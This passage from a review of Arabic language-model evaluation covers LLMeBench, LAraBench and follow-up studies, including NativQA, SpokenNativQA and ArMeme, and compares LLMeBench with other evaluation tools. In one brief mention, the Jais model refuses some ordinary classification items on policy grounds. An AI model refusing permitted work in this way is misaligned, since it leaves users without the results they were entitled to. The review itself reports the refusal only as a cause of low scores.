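| Stance of news headlines | 0.762 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| Truth of news claims | 0.704 | 0.638 | 0.688 |
| Questions with the same meaning | 0.935 | 0.925 | 0.972 |
| Sarcasm | 0.504 | 0.710 | 0.736 |

The comparison is rough, because Hasanaath and colleagues don't say how they averaged F1 across classes. LAraBench's sarcasm score covers only the sarcastic class, which is usually the harder one, so part of that gain may come from the metric. Only stance shows a large improvement that the metric seems unlikely to explain. But without examples, GPT-4o scored 0.352 on stance, less than half the older GPT-4's score in LAraBench. The prompt is a likely cause of the low score, since Hasanaath and colleagues chose their prompts by testing them on a single 14-billion-parameter model.

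LAraBench also measured how much the wording of the prompt matters. When classifying sentiment in Jordanian tweets, that model scored 35.6 with a question in English and 91.0 with an instruction in Arabic. The number of examples had a similar effect. According to the abstract, "just three" examples raised paraphrase detection from 56.1 to 87.0, but the results table shows 56.6 with three examples and 87.0 with five.

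Prompted models remained weakest at part-of-speech tagging. None scored above 24.1, and GPT-4o scored 3.9, while the fine-tuned 14B model reached 96.0. In LAraBench, GPT-4 reached 40% accuracy without examples on a test set of the same size, 680 sentences, from a later release of the same collection. A mismatch between GPT-4o's replies and the format that the scoring code expected is a more plausible explanation for the gap than GPT-4o being ten times worse at Arabic grammar than its predecessor. Post-processing still has to handle replies that depart from the requested format in *YallaMorph* (2026), a benchmark that tests GPT-5.4 and six other models on producing inflected Arabic words.

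Propaganda detection also remains difficult. One task in *ProBel* (2026) is simpler than LAraBench's because models only have to decide whether an Arabic text contains propaganda. Without examples, GPT-5 had a macro-F1 of 0.646 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.505, barely above the 0.499 for random guessing. Llama 3.1, a small open model from 2024, did better than both with 0.672, and a fine-tuned model reached 0.763. GPT-5 was about a year old when these results appeared, so the newest models may do better.

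Adapting a model to Arabic also helped on broader tests. *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling with Sparse MoE Fine-Tuning and Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2026) reports that an adapted DeepSeek-R1 averaged 80.2% on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, up from 73.6% before adaptation. GPT-5.1 averaged 77.9%. The leaderboard covers areas such as general knowledge, language competence and safety, so these percentages can't be compared with LAraBench's scores.

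## Later uses and comparison with other evaluation tools

After LAraBench, QCRI researchers and their interns used LLMeBench mainly to study Arabic social media. They also used it to release prompts and scripts for questions about local culture. In the documentation for version 1.1.0, Dalvi and colleagues ask users to cite two later papers, one about the language of prompts and the other about local questions, if they use assets from those papers.

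### Arabic or English prompts

LAraBench found almost no average difference between English and Arabic instructions for GPT-4. In *Native vs Non-Native Language Prompting*, Kmainasi, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked whether this held for other models. They used LLMeBench to test GPT-4o, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Jais-13b-chat on 11 Arabic datasets for tasks such as detecting spam, hate speech and propaganda. To limit costs, they cut each large test set to 1,000 items while keeping class proportions, which left 8,758 items in all.

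The text to classify was always Arabic. The English prompt gave the instruction and possible labels in English, the Arabic prompt gave both in Arabic, and the mixed prompt combined an Arabic instruction with English labels. Three models, three prompts, 11 datasets, and runs with and without examples made 198 set-ups, each of which needed its own post-processing function.

The table below shows the average of the 11 scores for each set-up. These averages are rough because the datasets use different metrics. Guessing averages 0.38, and the best task-specific systems average 0.70.

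| Model | Examples | Arabic prompt | Mixed prompt | English prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Jais-13b-chat | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Jais-13b-chat | 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The prompt language hardly mattered for GPT-4o but mattered a lot for the two smaller models. Jais, a model built for Arabic, did no better than guessing when the prompt was in Arabic. Kmainasi and colleagues suggest that this reflects the large share of English in its training data. They also note that most of its training instructions were translated from English.

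Some of Jais's low scores may have had little to do with how well it understood Arabic. With Arabic prompts and three examples, it sometimes classified one of the examples instead of the new text. It also refused some items on policy grounds and added explanations when the prompt asked only for a label. On hate speech, its macro-F1 with the Arabic prompt and no examples was 0.08, compared with 0.37 for guessing, which suggests that most of its replies were unusable or named the rarer class. The paper describes few-shot prompting as effective for Jais, but in its tables, adding examples lowered Jais's average score with all three prompts.

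Microsoft's content filter blocked GPT-4o on a few datasets, in about 25 of 1,000 cases. Kmainasi and colleagues gave those items random labels. In a two-class task, random labels are right about half the time, so on average they change accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. They also keep the test set the same for every model, unlike dropping the items.

### Questions about local culture

In *NativQA*, Hasan, Hasanain and colleagues (2024) wanted to test models on questions that people in a particular place actually ask. Residents of cities such as Doha, Dhaka and Istanbul first wrote queries on 18 everyday topics. GPT-4 then produced similar queries, and the team entered them all into Google. They collected about 155,000 questions, with answers and links to the source pages, from Google's "People also ask" box. Annotators removed unreliable websites and bad questions and corrected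 the answers, which left 63,757 question-answer pairs in seven languages. The test set contains 13,159 of these pairs.

Hasan and colleagues published their study in the *Findings* of the ACL conference in July 2025. They state that the prompts and evaluation scripts are part of LLMeBench, but do not say that they ran the experiments with it.

Open-ended answers are harder to score than labels. The study used BLEU, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and BERTScore, which uses a smaller language model to compare the meaning of the words in two texts. GPT-4o also rated each answer from 1 to 10 against the reference. These measures disagree sharply in places:

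| Language and city | Llama 3.1, BERTScore | GPT-4o, BERTScore | Llama 3.1, rating | GPT-4o, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla, Dhaka | 0.840 | 0.826 | 3.11 | 5.08 |
| Bangla, Kolkata | 0.453 | 0.821 | 3.63 | 5.71 |
| Arabic, Doha | 0.528 | 0.839 | 4.27 | 6.03 |
| English, Doha | 0.622 | 0.628 | 6.24 | 6.16 |

Llama's BERTScore in Bangla falls by almost half from Dhaka to Kolkata, although its Kolkata answers have slightly higher ratings. Mistral, another open model, has the same drop, but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash do not. The drop seems to come from the scoring, since BERTScore depends heavily on which language model is used for the comparison. GPT-4o and Gemini also have higher average BLEU scores and ratings than the two open models, so the evidence for their lead isn't limited to BERTScore.

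The wording of the prompt also changed the results. Llama 3.1 averaged a BLEU score of 0.186 in the main experiment. For a second experiment, Hasan and colleagues trained a copy of it on their data and tested both versions with randomly chosen instructions. The original model averaged 0.107 and the trained copy 0.163. Training therefore seems to have helped, but the original model still scored higher with the first prompt than the trained copy did with the new ones.

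People also rated GPT-4o's answers to 100 questions for each of seven language-city pairs. Its average accuracy was 4.91 out of 5 for English questions from Doha, but 3.41 for Bangla questions from Dhaka. Its common errors were wrong names, wrong numbers and outdated answers about the current year.

### Spoken questions and memes

*SpokenNativQA* (Alam, Hasan and Chowdhury, 2025) is a spoken version of the Doha questions. Native Arabic speakers read the questions aloud in Arabic and English, producing 33,081 recordings. The test used one recording of each question, 988 in Arabic and 2,322 in English. A speech recognition system turned each recording into text, and a language model answered the transcribed question. Alam and colleagues released their scripts as part of LLMeBench but did not state that they ran the tests with it.

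Speech recognition errors affected the answers mostly in English. With the original written questions in English, GPT-4o had a BERTScore of 0.641. This fell to 0.608 with Whisper, which had a word error rate of 10.6%, and to 0.539 with QCRI's Fanar, which had a rate of 33.8%. In Arabic, all four recognition systems had error rates of 12.5% or less, and GPT-4o's score fell by at most 0.010. In one case, Azure's system transcribed the English question "What is Doha known for food?" in Arabic script, and GPT-4o replied that the text wasn't in English.

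GPT-4o's BERTScore for the written Arabic questions was 0.545, against 0.839 in *NativQA* for the same test set. Alam and colleagues warn that differences in set-up and prompts may affect the comparison. For example, they based the word limit in each prompt on the length of the reference answer, which a real user wouldn't know. But their English score differs from *NativQA*'s by only 0.013, so most of the Arabic gap is more likely due to the use of a different language model to calculate BERTScore.

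In *ArMeme*, Alam, Hasnat and colleagues (2024) collected 5,725 Arabic memes from social media to study propaganda. They report using LLMeBench for zero-shot tests of GPT-4 on the memes' text. Annotators labeled each image as propaganda, not propaganda, other, or not a meme. About 66% were not propaganda, and always choosing that class would give a macro-F1 of only about 0.20. The annotators agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the team dropped about 200 memes for which no label had a majority.

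### Who uses LLMeBench

Alam co-wrote all four studies, and there is little evidence of use outside the Qatar group. In mid-2025, the software index Ecosyste.ms recorded 99 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and 21 forks (copies of the code) for the LLMeBench repository. It also recorded 24 downloads from PyPI in a month and no other packages that depended on LLMeBench. The download count excludes people who copy the code directly from GitHub, but 24 is still very low.

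Like the commits, most other contributions came from insiders. Nine of the eleven accounts that had proposed code changes belonged to people among the twelve committers, and the other two had proposed three changes in total. Six of the seven accounts that had reported problems or requested features also belonged to committers.

In March 2026, HBKU's page for the framework paper by Dalvi and colleagues showed 11 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications. Researchers can cite the paper without running the software. LLMeBench seems to have had its main influence so far through its own developers' datasets and studies.

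### The comparison in the 2024 paper

Dalvi and colleagues compared LLMeBench with three other tools. OpenAI Evals is OpenAI's evaluation package. The LM Evaluation Harness comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and OpenICL specialises in few-shot prompting. They summarised the differences as follows:

| Tool | Source of datasets | Models | Zero-shot and few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Evals | Fixed format | Any | Both |
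| LM Evaluation Harness | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Both |
| OpenICL | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, OpenAI | Both |
| LLMeBench | Custom | Any | Both |

The table understates what the Harness can do. "Hugging Face" is both a website and the company whose software library the Harness uses to load data. That library can read CSV and JSON files from the user's own disk, so a researcher can test a model on confidential data without uploading the dataset. The Harness also wasn't limited to Hugging Face models, since its first packaged release, in 2021, could call OpenAI's GPT-3.

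LLMeBench had an advantage with newer chat models. Many Harness tasks compare the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers and pick the highest, which avoids post-processing a written answer. But APIs for chat models such as GPT-4 don't provide these probabilities. Version 0.4.0 of the Harness, released in December 2023 between the LLMeBench preprint and the conference paper, added support for OpenAI's chat models, but only for tasks in which the model writes its answer.

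Dalvi and colleagues also called LLMeBench's caching "a rarity among its counterparts", but the 2021 Harness already stored model results by default, as did Stanford's HELM, which the table leaves out. The Harness identifies a stored result by the content of the request, so changing the prompt triggers a new call to the model. LLMeBench may reuse replies to the old prompt, but its stored files are easier to read.

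The comparison also has no column for how each tool picks examples. According to Dalvi and colleagues, OpenICL offered random selection, several similarity-based rules, and a model-based method, while LLMeBench had only MMR.

### Chat templates

Another criticism of the Harness was that it didn't use chat templates. A language model receives a conversation as one long text, and a chat template is the rule for adding markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the model's reply should start. Each family of models is trained with its own markers.

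If a tool sends a question without a chat model's formatting markers, the model may continue the question instead of answering it, or answer and then keep writing. This lowers its score for reasons unrelated to the task. Dalvi and colleagues warned that this could disadvantage small models in particular. LLMeBench avoided the problem by using FastChat for local models.

The criticism was fair in March 2024 but became outdated in the middle of that year, when version 0.4.3 of the Harness added an option to apply a model's own chat template and another to present solved examples as earlier turns of the conversation. The template is optional because a base model, which has had no chat training, should receive plain text. Two Harness scores for the same chat model may therefore differ only because one researcher turned the template on and the other didn't.

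### Choosing a tool in 2026

For most new tests of open models, the LM Evaluation Harness is a better starting point than LLMeBench. It has far more users and hundreds of ready-made tasks, and it can load a model's weights without a separate server. QCRI itself keeps a fork. The Harness also includes AraDiCE, a benchmark of Arabic dialects and culture that several LLMeBench developers helped create.

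LightEval, from Hugging Face, is similar to LLMeBench. It can run the same test through several engines, on local hardware or a hosted service, and save the result for every item. The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard uses LightEval, which makes it a natural choice for comparing a model with those on the leaderboard.

Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024, is better suited than LLMeBench to agents and safety tests. It lets a model take many steps and use tools inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't damage the user's computer. The scoring code can then examine the sandbox, for example to check whether the agent really fixed a program. LLMeBench users would have to build these features themselves. Inspect can also cache replies and rescore a finished run without calling the model again, two of LLMeBench's original selling points.

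LLMeBench is still better for older kinds of Arabic language tasks, such as splitting words into their parts or naming the propaganda techniques in a tweet. Its roughly 800 assets contain prompts and post-processing that would take months to recreate. It also selects examples that are similar to each test item but different from one another, whereas the LM Evaluation Harness normally draws them at random. LLMeBench is most clearly useful for repeating LAraBench or one of the later studies with a newer model.

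Such a user should expect some maintenance work. For example, some of OpenAI's reasoning models, including o1 and GPT-5, reject LLMeBench's default temperature of zero.

### Faulty test items

None of these tools can check whether the reference answers are correct. Hasan and colleagues print the sample question "Does UDST offer scholarships?" UDST is a university in Doha, but the reference answer is about free tuition at public schools. A model that correctly described the university's scholarships would get a low score in any of these frameworks. The item had already been through a review in which annotators checked the question and could correct the answer.

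Researchers working on Arabic have begun to study flaws in the benchmarks themselves. The 2025 survey *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models*, which reviews more than 40 benchmarks, warns that translated datasets often fit Arab culture poorly. QIMMA, an Arabic leaderboard from 2026, used language models and human reviewers to check existing benchmarks before testing any models on them, and found systematic faults in well-known ones.

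Faulty test items matter more as models improve. If 5% of a test's gold labels are wrong, a model that answers every item correctly scores only 95%. A model that scores 97% must have matched some of the errors, perhaps because it saw the test during training. A few wrong labels made little difference to the conclusion when GPT-4 scored 0.569 on ArSAS, but they could decide which of two strong models ranks first when their scores are a point apart.
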